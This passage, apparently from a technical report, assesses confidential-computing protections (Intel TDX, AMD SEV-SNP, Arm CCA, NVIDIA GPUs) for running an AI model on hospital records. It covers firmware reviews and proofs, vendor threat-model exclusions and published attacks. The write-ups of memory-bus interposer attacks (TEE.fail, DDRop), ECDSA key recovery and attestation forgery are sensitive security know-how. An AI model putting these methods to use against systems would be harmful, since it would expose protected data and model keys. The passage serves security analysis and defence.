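These figures vary in precision. The TDX module figure is a minimum, since Swidowski and colleagues report that version 1.5 added 34,862 lines to version 1.0, of which 8,034 define configuration data and state tables. Intel lists the loaders' source as a 4.5 MB download, from which the number of lines is hard to estimate. The Linux figure includes drivers and code for processor types that a single VM never uses, so the VM runs much less code than that.

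A fuller count of trusted firmware is available for Arm. *CCX* (2026), a design for running SGX programs on Arm processors, builds on about 593,000 lines of firmware, roughly 143,000 of them in a cryptographic library, and adds the whole SGX architecture in 4,462 lines. The rules that isolate an enclave can therefore be very compact, but in this design they depend on firmware more than 100 times as large.

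AI software quickly erodes that advantage. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) measured 34,865 lines of trusted code in a baseline that runs a neural network in the protected part of a small device. Most of those lines were in the neural-network library, and a redesign that moved the library out of the trusted code left 1,523 lines. A data-centre GPU server has no such arrangement, so its inference software stays in the TCB. ANSSI notes that SGX lacks GPU support, so it is not a ready alternative for the hospital's model. ANSSI adds that frameworks for running whole applications inside an enclave cancel the benefit of a smaller TCB.

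If *T* is the TCB of the ordinary VM, *H* the host software and *F* the added trusted firmware, the confidential VM's TCB is roughly *T* − *H* + *F*. It is smaller as long as *H* is larger than *F*, which is very likely when the host runs Linux. But the guest kernel, the GPU software and the inference server all remain in the confidential VM's TCB. An SGX enclave written for one task is small, and so is the TDX module compared with a full hypervisor and host operating system, but the total that the hospital must trust when a confidential VM runs an AI model is not.

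### Whether removing the host matters more

Size may be the wrong measure of the code that must still be trusted. A line count treats all code alike, but an attacker must find both a bug in the guest kernel and a way to reach it. Kleen and Reshetova's *Intel® Trust Domain Extension Linux\* Guest Kernel Security Specification* states that the main goal of TDX is to remove the VM's need to trust the host. On an ordinary server, an administrator can read a VM's memory without exploiting a bug. Removing that power could be worth more than deleting a million lines of guest code that no attacker can reach. Swidowski and colleagues also see protection against insiders as a particular strength of TDX, despite the flaws they found.

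This is a good argument against judging confidential VMs by their total size, but size still matters. The excluded host still supplies the VM's devices and much of its input, so every driver that accepts data from the host is a possible route for attack, and removing unused drivers directly reduces that exposure. An outsider who attacks the inference server over the network also faces the same code whether or not the VM is confidential.

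The argument also depends on the host's operator being outside the TCB. If customers can verify every boot stage, the operator's administrators lose direct access to the weights and records, which is a large gain even though the VM still contains millions of lines of code. If the operator supplies a closed paravisor, the protection is mainly against individual employees and intruders in the hypervisor, because customers must still trust the company that signs and ships the paravisor.

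## Reviews and proofs of the trusted firmware

A signature on firmware proves who made the code but doesn't show that the code is correct. Security depends heavily on the chip maker's firmware because the hypervisor still assigns memory and processor time, and a more privileged component must check each request. Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Design and Verification of the Arm Confidential Compute Architecture*, explain why Arm put most of these checks in firmware. Hardware checks would have needed complex new instructions and a large record for every page of memory, which would have slowed address translation. Arm's hardware therefore makes one simple ownership check on each memory access, and firmware called the Realm Management Monitor (RMM) performs the other checks.

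*Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) Security Review* (Aktas, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) describes Intel's TDX module, which has a similar role, as essentially a second hypervisor. A bug in either program can expose every confidential VM on the server. Outsiders have looked for such bugs by reading the code, proving mathematically that it has certain properties, and modelling the messages it exchanges.

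### Google's reviews of Intel TDX

Aktas and colleagues from Google Cloud and Project Zero, Google's bug-hunting group, reviewed TDX 1.0 for nine months before Intel released it. They had the source code of the TDX module and its loaders, Intel's design documents and regular meetings with Intel's engineers. They did not have the hardware designs, the processor's microcode (the low-level program that implements complex instructions), the source code of MCHECK (Intel's closed-source platform check) or a TDX machine to test. They excluded the host's software and the enclaves that sign attestation reports from the review.

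The team identified 81 potential lines of attack and confirmed 10 security issues. The review also led to five changes that added further defences. SecurityWeek reports that logic errors were the most common kind of vulnerability and that only two of the vulnerabilities concerned memory safety (access to memory outside the intended range).

The worst bug was in the module that initialises TDX. The module mishandled interrupts when it returned control to untrusted software, so host code could run with the module's privileges and compromise any VM. Intel fixed all the confirmed issues before the processors went into production. The design also had a weakness, because Intel's signed start-up modules all run in the same privileged context. A bug in one of them can undermine TDX even if that module is unrelated to it.

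Microsoft and Intel jointly reviewed version 1.5 and listed six vulnerabilities. Google examined the same version in 2025, concentrating on live migration and on VMs nested inside a confidential VM. This time Swidowski and colleagues had a TDX machine and wrote their own toolkit for running experiments on it. They also used Google's Gemini language model to search the code, although experts had to check each of its findings by hand. Frama-C, a program that analyses C code mathematically, flagged several possible memory errors, but all were false alarms.

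The review found five vulnerabilities, and Intel's *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* reports another 35 weaknesses, bugs and suggestions. Four of the vulnerabilities could leak the TDX module's own memory. The fifth gave a hostile hypervisor full control of a VM during live migration, which moves a running VM to another server.

The attack exploited a pause in VM migration. The TDX module on the receiving server imports the VM's settings in encrypted pieces and pauses if an interrupt arrives. During the pause, the hypervisor could call the function that sets up a new VM, with debugging switched on and another setting deliberately invalid. The function stored the debug setting, rejected the call because of the invalid one, and did not undo the change. When the hypervisor resumed the import, the module treated the VM as open to debugging, which gives the host access to all its memory.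 The operator did not need two servers, because one machine could act as both ends of the migration.

Each function checked its own input, and the flaw appeared only when one ran in the middle of the other. Intel fixed it by adding a state that blocks the set-up function once an import has begun. Google found no evidence that anyone had used any of the five vulnerabilities against its customers.

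In August 2026, Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* (2026) announced several more TDX firmware vulnerabilities that could let a privileged host bypass attestation checks or decrypt protected memory. Google had already patched its servers. Repeated reviews have made TDX safer, but they don't show how many bugs remain, and each new feature adds code that earlier reviewers never saw.

Swidowski and colleagues recommend machine-wide switches that turn off unused features and appear in the attestation report. The hospital can already check that its own VM was built without migration support, which blocks the worst of the five flaws.

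Automated tools may eventually do more of this work. *A Case Study in Firmware Verification* (2026) ran six analysers on the production TDX module and identified obstacles specific to firmware, but its results are still far from a proof that the module isolates VMs.

### The proof of Arm's monitor

Li and colleagues, from Columbia University and Arm, produced such a proof for an early prototype of the RMM. Arm calls a confidential VM a Realm. The proof also covers the EL3 Monitor, a small program that runs with the processor's highest privileges and updates the hardware's table of page ownership.

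The proof establishes confidentiality and integrity. Confidentiality means that no other Realm or untrusted software can observe changes a Realm makes to its private data. Integrity means that a Realm never observes changes to that data that it did not make. The hypervisor may still take memory back, in which case the Realm's next access to it fails, so the proof does not guarantee that a Realm keeps running.

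To prove these properties, the researchers defined an ideal machine in which every Realm has its own separate memory and registers. Data can cross the boundary only under six explicit rules, for example when a Realm writes to shared memory or passes values in a call to the hypervisor. They then defined a relation *R*(*s*, *t*), which holds when a state *s* of the real system and a state *t* of the ideal machine give the same data for every access. The core of the proof has this form:

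If *R*(*s*, *t*) holds and the real system moves from *s* to *s*′, the ideal machine can move from *t* to some *t*′ such that *R*(*s*′, *t*′) holds.

The proof covers steps taken by the firmware, the hypervisor and the Realms, so an attack on the real system would also have to work on the ideal machine, where the separate memory rules it out. A reader needs to check only the roughly 200 lines that define the ideal machine instead of the much longer firmware specification, though the hardware model must also be right.

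That hardware model has to account for several processor cores running the firmware at once, and for Arm processors possibly reordering memory operations. The researchers did most of the proof on a simpler model, where all operations take effect in a single order. They then proved six conditions under which the firmware behaves the same way on hardware that reorders memory operations. The result holds for every possible interleaving of the cores' work.

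The RMM keeps a list of each Realm's virtual processors and a counter of how many remain. To remove a processor, the prototype cleared its entry in the list and then lowered the counter. If the hardware reordered these two writes, another core could see a count of zero and destroy the list while it still contained an entry. A barrier instruction prevents this by forcing the intended order. Ordinary testing could easily miss such a bug because it appears only with unlucky timing.

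The work exposed other bugs, which Arm's developers confirmed. The firmware did not clear some registers before it returned to the hypervisor, so those registers could leak a Realm's data. It also let the hypervisor create two data pages for one address in a Realm and swap them, which broke integrity. A similar proof for TDX would probably have exposed the migration flaw too, if its model included interrupted commands.

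The prototype RMM had about 3,500 lines of code, and the critical runtime parts of the EL3 Monitor had about 800. The proof took 20,600 lines in Coq, a program that checks each logical step. It left out about 600 lines of start-up code and the cryptographic library used for attestation. It also assumed that the relation *R* holds when the machine boots, and it excluded side channels and physical attacks.

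### What has changed in the RMM since

Arm has continued to combine methods. *Verification of the Realm Management Monitor ABI* (Vafeiadi Bila, 2024) describes how Arm's engineers translated the RMM's written specification by hand into HOL4, another proof checker. They proved, among other things, that each page of a Realm's private data appears only once in the Realm's protected address space and that only the page's owner can access it. Such proofs can reveal mistakes in the specification before anyone writes the code.

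Arm checks the code itself with CBMC, a tool that examines all runs of a C program up to a set length. The tests check whether a command meets the success and failure conditions in the specification. According to the documentation page *CBMC*, from an older release of the RMM, only some commands had such tests, and some of the tests reported errors. In *Verifying components of Arm® Confidential Computing Architecture with ESBMC*, Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) applied a second checker, ESBMC, because a single tool can miss bugs. ESBMC also found failures to meet the specification.

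The RMM has grown since the prototype, which gave the hypervisor 19 commands. Device assignment, which lets a Realm use a physical device directly, adds another 19, and a feature that divides a Realm into isolated compartments adds nine. Version 0.8.0 includes both, according to the project's manual, *Realm Management Monitor* (2026). Its release notes list many fixes to device assignment, some for errors in locking, state changes and the use of random numbers. The manual still lists wider CBMC coverage as future work.

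Some of the changes should limit the damage from bugs. Since version 0.7.0, attestation and random-number generation have run as separate programs with fewer privileges than the rest of the RMM. But the 2022 proof does not apply to the current code. This matters for AI because an Arm server would need device assignment to give a GPU direct access to a Realm's memory, and device assignment is among the newest parts of the RMM and was not in the prototype.

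### The Tamarin analysis of AMD's interface

AMD's corresponding firmware runs on the security processor. In *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP Software Interface*, Paradžik, Derek and Horvat (2024) examined the messages that this firmware exchanges with VMs and the hypervisor. Their model covers launching a VM, attestation, key derivation, moving memory to disk and live migration. It follows AMD's September 2023 specification, and they consulted the published source code where the specification was unclear.

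They used Tamarin, a tool for analysing security protocols. Tamarin's adversary carries every message and can read, change, withhold or invent messages, but cannot break the cryptography. If *m* is a message, *k* a key and *n* a number used only once with that key, the model contains the rule

dec(enc(*m*, *k*, *n*), *k*, *n*) = *m*

and an adversary without *k* learns nothing from the encrypted message. Tamarin searches for a sequence of events that violates a stated property. If the search finishes without finding one, the property is proved for the model.

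AMD's specification doesn't define any security properties for the interface, so the researchers wrote nearly a hundred of their own. They proved, for example, that the firmware never reuses a nonce with the same key, a mistake that can expose encrypted data.

The researchers also found that messages between a VM and the firmware are not tied to a particular machine. A cloud provider could exploit this weakness to convince the hospital that its VM is on a machine with up-to-date firmware when it is not. They proposed small changes that would let customers detect a move to a vulnerable machine. They did not try the attacks on real hardware.

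A symbolic model like this one is good at finding unexpected sequences of legitimate messages, but it leaves out almost everything below the message level. Paradžik and colleagues deliberately omitted memory encryption and the structure of AMD's page-ownership table. Their model also cannot detect a weak signature scheme or firmware code that departs from the specification.

### Failures below AMD's firmware interface

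The page-ownership table can take up 16 gigabytes on a large server, too much to keep on the chip. AMD stores it in main memory, where its own entries protect it from the hypervisor. While the machine is still setting up the table, those entries do not exist yet, so the security processor has to block writes from the main processor cores by other means. In *RMPocalypse*, Schlüter and Shinde (2025) found that this temporary protection was incomplete and the hypervisor could still write to the table. Corrupting one entry was enough to defeat SEV-SNP. On three generations of AMD processors, the researchers forged attestation reports, enabled debugging on protected VMs, injected code and restored old register contents. AMD acknowledged the flaw as CVE-2025-0033.

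Further attacks in 2026 exploited the Infinity Fabric, the network inside AMD's processors. *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* explains that chip makers now build large processors from several pieces of silicon joined by fast links, and that AMD designed its links for performance in ways that leave security gaps. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) redirected traffic on this network so that the security processor initialised the system incorrectly. They could then read and write a victim's memory and forge attestation reports.

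*BREAKFAST* (2026) corrupts the security processor's exchanges with main memory. Staleus, described in *Third Interconnect Attack to Break AMD SEV-SNP*, a summary posted by pipogipo, causes the security processor and the main cores to see different contents in memory. Mior is another 2026 attack on the Infinity Fabric.

CVE-2024-56161 is a flaw in how AMD processors verify microcode updates. The processors should accept only updates that AMD has signed, but Google researchers found that the signature check relied on an unsuitable hash function. Anyone who knew the function's key could make altered microcode that passed the check, and the researchers had obtained the key. An attacker with administrator rights on the host could therefore change how the processor behaves. AMD disclosed the flaw in February 2025 and issued updates.

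Google reviewed Intel's firmware and the RMM proof was about Arm's, so the table covers whether the same methods would have caught these flaws if applied to AMD's.

| Failure | Assumption that failed | Tamarin model or RMM-style proof | Source-code review |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMPocalypse | Only the security processor can write to the ownership table during set-up | No. The model omits the table, and the proof assumes a correct state at boot | Possibly, if reviewers also studied the hardware barriers |
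| FABRICKED | Traffic inside the chip goes where the security processor sends it | No. Both take correct routing for granted | Only if the review covered how the host configures the network |
| BREAKFAST | The security processor's exchanges with memory are reliable | No, for the same reason | Only with the same wider scope |
| Staleus | The security processor and the main cores see the same memory contents | No. Both leave out this kind of disagreement | Unlikely from firmware code alone |
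| CVE-2024-56161 | Only AMD can produce microcode that the processor accepts | No. The model treats signatures as unforgeable, and the proof takes the processor's behaviour as given | Only with access to the microcode loader |

Proofs are still useful. The RMM proof led to fixes for real bugs, and both attackers and careful reviewers can use its written assumptions to decide where to look next. Schlüter and Shinde found RMPocalypse by combining AMD's published firmware source with its documentation and patents, which is close to what a broad review would do. The more serious problem is that the assumptions concern parts of the machine that vendors document poorly.

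Some researchers are extending formal methods into this area. *Formal Specification and Verification of Architecturally-defined Attestation Mechanisms* includes provisioning and initialisation in its models of Arm CCA and Intel TDX, instead of starting when a customer requests an attestation report. *Sockeye* (2025) uses hardware reference manuals to prove properties of platform configurations and find bugs in them. An undocumented register or a chip that departs from its manual could still invalidate such a proof.

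Until those proofs cover whole platforms, customers depend on patches. The hospital can refuse to send records to a server whose attestation report shows outdated firmware, but Swidowski and colleagues point out that TDX has no way to notify a VM when the firmware beneath it changes. A VM that passed its check at startup may run for months on firmware that has since been found vulnerable. The hospital's client should request new reports regularly and raise the minimum accepted version whenever the chip maker publishes a fix.

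## What chip makers exclude, and the physical attacks that test the exclusion

Chip makers patch the flaws they accept responsibility for, but they may never release a fix for an attack outside their published threat model. Customers therefore need to read the exclusions as carefully as the guarantees.

AMD's exclusions are the easiest to find. Table 1 in AMD's white paper on SEV-SNP has two entries for physical attacks. SEV-SNP covers "Offline DRAM analysis" of removed memory but not "Active DRAM corruption" on a running machine. (DRAM is ordinary main memory, and DDR is the standard for its connection to the processor.) In 2020, AMD said it excluded active attacks because they are very complex and need a lot of local access and resources.

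Intel claims full protection of memory against software attacks, but against physical attacks it claims only partial confidentiality, little or no integrity, and no defence against the replay of old data. Arm excludes more. *Enabling Realms with the Arm Confidential Compute Architecture* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023), three of whose seven authors worked at Arm, assumes an attacker with no physical access, which puts even cold-boot attacks out of scope. Arm (2022) notes that stopping physical probing and replay would take additional hardware.

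NVIDIA protects the link to the GPU and leaves protecting main memory to the CPU maker. Nertney and Mandakolathur say the newer link encryption protects against physical attacks on that link. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing*, a set of personal notes on the system, lists denial of service, opening the chip package, and probing the memory inside it as out of scope.

| Threat | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX | Arm CCA | NVIDIA GPUs |
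|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of service | Out of scope for the VM | No guarantee in the Linux threat model for confidential VMs | Out of scope | Out of scope |
| Side channels | No hardware defence against cache attacks such as Prime+Probe, or against fingerprinting of programs | Cache timing left to software in the VM | Left to software, with hardware features to help | Among the threats the white paper addresses |
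| Attacks on a live memory bus | Tampering out of scope | Reading partly covered, replay out of scope | Out of scope | PCIe traffic covered, main memory left to the CPU |
| Opening and probing the chip | No entry | No entry | Out of scope, like all physical access | Out of scope |
| Supply chain | No entry, and the chip counts as fully trusted | No entry | No entry | Customers should check hardware certificates and firmware signatures |

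The supply-chain row is nearly empty because these documents assume the chip is genuine. The side-channel row has already mattered in practice. In 2026, researchers published TDXRay, a tool that tracks a confidential VM's memory accesses from the host. Intel responded in a document also titled *TDXRay* (2026) that software inside the TEE can prevent the leak by following Intel's existing guidance. AMD, in its own *TDXRay* document, places the techniques among "already known, documented, and out-of-scope behaviors". The AI company is therefore responsible for limiting what such traces reveal about the hospital's records.

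### Watching the bus and tampering with it

Intel and AMD exclude bus monitoring from their threat models, although the Confidential Computing Consortium counts it as a basic attack within scope. The Consortium warns that vendors differ but does not mention this difference. A customer who relied on the Consortium's paper would have expected more protection than either company offered.

AMD's documents don't quite agree on which physical attacks are out of scope. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues extracted secret keys by recording encrypted traffic between a processor and its memory. AMD's response, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), announces no mitigation because "physical vector attacks are out of scope", and refers readers to Table 1. But that table puts one physical attack in scope and excludes only the corruption of memory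 in use. It has no entry for recording a running machine's traffic without changing it. A month earlier, in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), AMD cited the same table to exclude an attack called Battering RAM. The table fits that case better, because Battering RAM interferes with memory.

Intel's announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) also treats the research as out of scope. Intel's paper on memory protection, which first appeared a month later, defines the limit more exactly. Intel's encryption keeps data confidential from an attacker who sees the ciphertext only once, such as a thief with a removed memory module, but not from one who watches it while the data is changing, such as someone monitoring a live bus.

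### Why encrypted memory repeats itself

Intel and AMD servers encrypt memory deterministically, which means that the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext until the key changes. Intel's method, AES-XTS, splits each 64-byte cache line into four blocks of 16 bytes. In slightly simplified form, the processor encrypts a block *P* at address *a* as

*C* = E(*k*₁, *P* ⊕ *T*) ⊕ *T*, where *T* = E(*k*₂, *a*)

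Here E is the AES cipher, *k*₁ and *k*₂ are secret keys, and ⊕ is bitwise XOR. The term *T*, called the tweak, makes equal data encrypt differently at different addresses. The keys and the tweak for a given address don't change between writes, so writing the same data there again produces the same ciphertext.

If a block in the VM's memory holds only a yes or a no, its ciphertext has just two possible values. An attacker who learns which is which can read the block from then on. Intel calls this kind of encryption a codebook. Software can hide the pattern by mixing new random bits into a block on every write, but that takes extra storage. Adding random bits only once just makes the codebook larger.

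Wilke exploited the repetition on SEV-SNP with software alone, because AMD stopped the hypervisor from writing to a VM's memory but let it read the ciphertext. SGX and TDX block both reads and writes. AMD has since added ciphertext hiding, which blocks the hypervisor's reads. These controls have no effect on an interposer, a small circuit placed between a processor and its memory, because it intercepts data after the data has left the chip.

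Deterministic encryption also does not guarantee freshness, meaning that a read returns the latest version written, so it is open to replay attacks. Adding a message authentication code (MAC), a short keyed checksum stored with each block, does not prevent these attacks by itself. *SecDDR* (2022) explains that an attacker can restore an old block together with its old MAC, and the pair passes the check. The processor must then protect the MACs too, and fetching the extra security data on each memory access slows programs down.

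The SGX version for personal computers had this protection. Its tweak changed on every write, according to *TEE Anchor* (2026), so it resisted the attacks that now work on servers. Chuang and colleagues write that the server version dropped this protection to raise the supported encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. A model of several hundred gigabytes would be impractical under the older limit.

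Intel offers TDX in two integrity modes. Logical integrity mode, the default, relies on the ownership bit, which cannot detect data changed outside the chip. Cryptographic integrity mode adds a MAC of about 28 bits to each line. The processor computes the MAC from the ciphertext, the tweak, the ownership bit and a secret key, so data that has been altered or moved to another address almost always fails the check. But the calculation includes no counter, so an old line with its old MAC still passes. Intel therefore claims no protection against physical replay in either mode.

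An operator who switches on the stronger mode also gets less reliable memory, because Intel stores the MAC in space normally reserved for error-correcting codes. This avoids extra traffic but leaves fewer bits for repairing faults.

### BadRAM and Battering RAM

The cheapest attacks make two addresses lead to the same place in memory. Every memory module carries a chip that reports the module's size when the machine starts. In BadRAM, disclosed in 2024, researchers used about $10 of equipment to rewrite that chip so that it reported twice the module's real size. The processor then used addresses beyond the real size, which the module mapped to memory already in use. A hypervisor could reach a protected page through the second address, which AMD's ownership table treated as a different page. This broke SEV-SNP's protection, including its attestation.

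Firmware can detect this trick at boot. Intel's platform firmware checks for duplicate addresses before it enables confidential computing. AMD also added a firmware check in response to BadRAM.

The Battering RAM attack starts after the boot-time memory check has finished. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, describes an interposer costing less than $50, with a microcontroller that can ground two of the address lines on a DDR4 memory bus. While the machine boots, the interposer does nothing and the memory looks normal. Once the protected program is running, the attacker switches the lines so that two addresses lead to the same memory cell. The attacker can then capture ciphertext in one place and put it back in another. On SGX, the researchers could read and write an enclave's memory in plaintext, and on SEV-SNP they could falsify attestation.

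### WireTap and TEE.fail

An attacker can record memory traffic and look for repeated ciphertexts without changing anything in memory. The WireTap attack did this on DDR4 servers with third-generation Intel Xeon processors. Particle.news' *WireTap Attack Steals Intel SGX Attestation Keys via DDR4 Interposer* reports that the attack used equipment costing less than $1,000 and extracted an SGX attestation key in about 45 minutes.

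The same group then targeted DDR5, the memory in current servers, with TEE.fail. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts for under $1,000. They used tweezers, simple soldering irons and an outdated logic analyser, an instrument that records digital signals. The equipment could not keep up with DDR5 at full speed, so they slowed the memory down.

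Their interposer could monitor only one memory channel, while Intel requires at least 16 DDR5 channels before it enables TDX. So the researchers worked out how the processor spreads addresses across its memory modules, and changed the operating system so that the target data landed on the monitored channel. They flushed the processor's caches to force that data onto the bus, and used their control of the host to run the protected program in small steps while they recorded the traffic.

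Their main target was Intel's Provisioning Certification Enclave, which holds a machine-specific key that certifies the keys used to sign SGX and TDX attestation reports. The enclave signs with ECDSA, which needs a new secret number *k* for every signature. To compute with *k* quickly, the enclave cuts it into pieces of *w* bits, prepares a table of 2^*w* values, and looks up one value for each piece. The researchers recorded the ciphertexts of the table and matched each looked-up value to its entry, which gave them *k* piece by piece.

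Knowing *k* is enough to obtain the private key. An ECDSA signature consists of two numbers, *r* and *s*, where

*s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *r d*) mod *n*

Here *h* is the hash of the signed message, *d* is the private key and *n* is a public constant. The attacker has *r*, *s* and *h*, so

*d* = *r*⁻¹(*s k* − *h*) mod *n*

One recorded signature was sufficient. The machine was fully patched, and Intel's service rated its status as up to date.

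On AMD's Zen 5 processors, the researchers extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, inside a confidential VM. OpenSSL's code was constant-time, meaning its running time does not depend on the secret, but this does not protect the keys when an attacker can compare the stored values. Ciphertext hiding did not prevent the attack either. The extracted keys belonged to a program in the VM and were not AMD's attestation keys.

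This kind of attack is probably a poor way to copy model weights directly. It works best on data with few possible values, and most of the weights are in the GPU package during use, where an interposer on the main memory cannot read them. The short secrets in the VM are a greater concern for the AI company, because an attacker who obtains the model key while the VM is using it can later decrypt the stored copy of the weights.

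### What one stolen attestation key does to other machines

A program that verifies a TDX report normally checks that the signature traces back to Intel and that the platform is up to date. Unless it also requires a particular processor, it accepts reports signed with a key from any genuine, patched machine. An attacker can therefore buy a server, extract its key at home, and sign reports for software running elsewhere without a TEE.

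An attack on a machine that the hospital has never used can therefore expose the hospital's records. Suppose an intruder redirects the hospital's connection to an ordinary server, which presents a forged report containing the AI company's approved measurement. The hospital's client accepts the report and encrypts the records with a key that the intruder holds. The same kind of report could cause the key-release service to release the model key. Both could happen even if the server that the AI company rents is in a well-guarded building and has no attack device attached. Intel can revoke a key that it knows was stolen, but the attacked machine in this experiment still appeared to be in good order.

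Chuang and colleagues tested the consequences on real systems. In BuilderNet, a part of the Ethereum blockchain system that handles millions of dollars a month, a malicious operator could extract configuration secrets and trade ahead of other users without detection. The researchers also used forged TDX reports to defeat the protection of applications that relied on dstack, a toolkit for running applications inside TDX. These applications included a web interface for a language model.

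The researchers did this without breaking an NVIDIA GPU. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* explains that NVIDIA's attestation reports are not bound to the VM that a GPU serves, so the researchers could take a valid report from a GPU in a different computer and present it as their own. Normally the VM checks its GPU, and the CPU's attestation shows that the VM is running the right checking code. If an attacker can forge the CPU's report, a genuine GPU report is no longer evidence of where the model is running.

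A shared secret can also spread the damage. Secret, a blockchain network that uses SGX, gives the same master key to all the computers that validate its transactions. The researchers used their interposer to take a private key from one computer's enclave, then used that key to get the network's master key. An AI company that sends the same model key to hundreds of servers takes a similar risk, because a thief needs to steal it from only one of them.

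Stealing attestation secrets does not always require physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors. The researchers ran their own code on the security processor and exploited faulty access controls to read the seed from which the chip derives its attestation keys. AMD uses version-dependent keys to expose outdated firmware, but someone with the seed could get around this protection.

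### DDRop

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) brought active tampering to DDR5, whose command bus design makes Battering RAM's address trick impractical. The attack instead uses an interposer to cause an error in a write command, so the memory module discards the command. The interposer also blocks the alert that the module would normally send to the processor. The old data stays in place, and the processor later reads it as if it were new.

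The parts cost $159 per device, excluding labour and development, when the researchers ordered enough for ten. The board runs at full DDR5 speed, so the attacker does not have to slow the memory, as TEE.fail did. Installing the board takes minutes, and after that the attacker works entirely through software, with control of the hypervisor and boot firmware. The researchers have published the designs and the code.

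The attack on TDX targets the tables that translate a VM's addresses into physical ones. The TDX module keeps these tables encrypted and fills each new one with empty entries. The attacker first leaves suitable ciphertext in the memory that will hold the table, then drops the module's writes. This works every time and leaves the module with a table full of entries that the attacker chose, so a VM under the attacker's control can reach any physical address in the machine.

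In TDX's default mode, the attacker can use this access to turn on debugging for someone else's VM. Without the victim's encryption key, the attacker can only write data that decrypts to noise, but the debug setting is a single bit, so each write has a one-in-two chance of turning it on. If the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of four attempts succeeds is 1 − (1/2)⁴, or about 94 per cent. The hypervisor then reads the victim's memory in plaintext and restores the original ciphertext. The victim keeps running, and its attestation looks the same as before.

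Cryptographic integrity mode stops that attack, because data written under one VM's key fails the check under another's. It does not stop attackers from changing their own VM's records. The researchers started their own VM, replaced its launch measurement with a legitimate VM's, and requested an attestation report. The TDX module signed the false measurement. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that this was the first interposer attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system instead of only reading from it.

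For the AI company, this may be worse than a stolen key. A hostile operator could start a VM that copies out whatever it receives and give it the measurement of the approved software. The key-release service would receive a valid report from a genuine Intel processor, in the expected data centre, with the latest firmware. Nothing in the report would cause the service to withhold the model key or the hospital's client to withhold the records.

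DDRop also interferes with confidential VMs on AMD, where a dropped write breaks SEV-SNP's integrity rule without touching the ownership table.

| Attack | Memory | Equipment | Method | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | DDR4 | About $10 | Makes a module report a false size | Broke SEV-SNP, including attestation |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under $50 | Redirects addresses after boot | Read and wrote SGX memory, falsified SEV-SNP attestation |
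| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Records traffic | Extracted an SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Records traffic | Extracted the key behind SGX and TDX attestation, and signing keys from a VM on AMD |
| DDRop | DDR5 | $159 in parts | Drops writes | Read other VMs in TDX's default mode, forged TDX measurements in both modes |

### The argument over physical access

Vendors argue that data centres are responsible for physical security. Every interposer attack requires someone to reach the server and fit a device, and *TEE Anchor* agrees that machines in tightly guarded cloud data centres resist these attacks better. Stronger encryption would also reduce speed, memory capacity or reliability for every customer, including those with little reason to fear a physical attack. It would not help owners of existing servers. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated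 that a microcode update cannot change the memory encryption engine, so a fix has to wait for new processors.

Even so, chip makers seem to fix some excluded flaws when they can do so in firmware. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* concerns another attack that needs physical access and that AMD considers outside its threat model. AMD still released fixes for several processor families as an extra layer of defence.

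Critics reply that the operator already has physical access. De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider. They say an interposer could reach a machine through rogue technicians and contractors, tampering with servers or memory modules during delivery, or legal compulsion. Chuang and colleagues see the largest gap in blockchain networks that let anyone join with their own hardware, because there the machine's owner is the person the TEE is meant to restrain.

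The critics are right about a hostile operator. AMD argued in 2020 that attacks on a live bus require both physical access and considerable resources, but the resources now amount to a few hundred dollars and some skill. Access is still a serious obstacle for an intruder on another continent or a tenant on the same server, but the company that owns the building already has it. That company is restrained by its contracts, its reputation and the law.

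Since TEE.fail was disclosed, according to Chuang and colleagues, several services have begun to check where their hardware is as well as what it runs. They verify that it is in a trusted cloud, or accept only listed processors from secure sites. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) and *TEE Anchor* propose more systematic ways to do this. These checks would stop someone who extracts a key from a server at home and uses it to impersonate a cloud machine, but not an operator who fits DDRop to a listed processor in a listed building. The customer therefore still has to trust the operator to guard the site.

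### The host can always stop the service

All these designs leave the host in charge of processor time and memory, so they cannot guarantee that a protected program keeps running. AMD guarantees that the hypervisor can always regain control from a VM, for instance through a timer, and can end the VM without its consent, but it does not guarantee the VM any minimum running time. These choices go together because a VM that could refuse to stop would let one customer take over a machine that the operator has to share among many.

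When a hypervisor takes memory back from a confidential VM on Arm, the trusted firmware wipes it first, so the VM may stop but its data stays secret. If the host overwrites a TDX VM's private memory, the processor detects the damage on the next read and returns an error instead of false data. If the TDX module reads a damaged line, the processor shuts down the protected mode. These integrity checks prevent wrong results, but the workload may stop before it produces any.

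The Confidential Computing Consortium leaves protection against outages to software projects and service providers. For the hospital, an outage would delay summaries of its records, and a hostile operator could choose when it happens. An operator who stops a VM may also restart it from old stored data, which threatens more than availability. The usual remedy for an outage is a second operator in another data centre. The AI company would then have to release its model key at two sites, and somebody could fit an interposer at either one.

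## False answers from an untrusted operating system or hypervisor

A hostile host can also keep a protected program running but give it false answers. Memory encryption and access control stop the operator from reading the program's data, but the program still relies on the host for memory, the time, random numbers and files. In *Iago Attacks* (2013), Checkoway and Shacham showed that well-chosen false answers can make such a program undermine its own security. They named the attack after the character who deceives Othello.

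In an Iago attack, a malicious kernel (the core of an operating system) makes a protected process act against its interests by manipulating the return values of system calls, which are a program's requests to the kernel. This definition assumes that the kernel cannot read or change the program's memory and can only control what the system calls return.

### How a request for memory can hand over control

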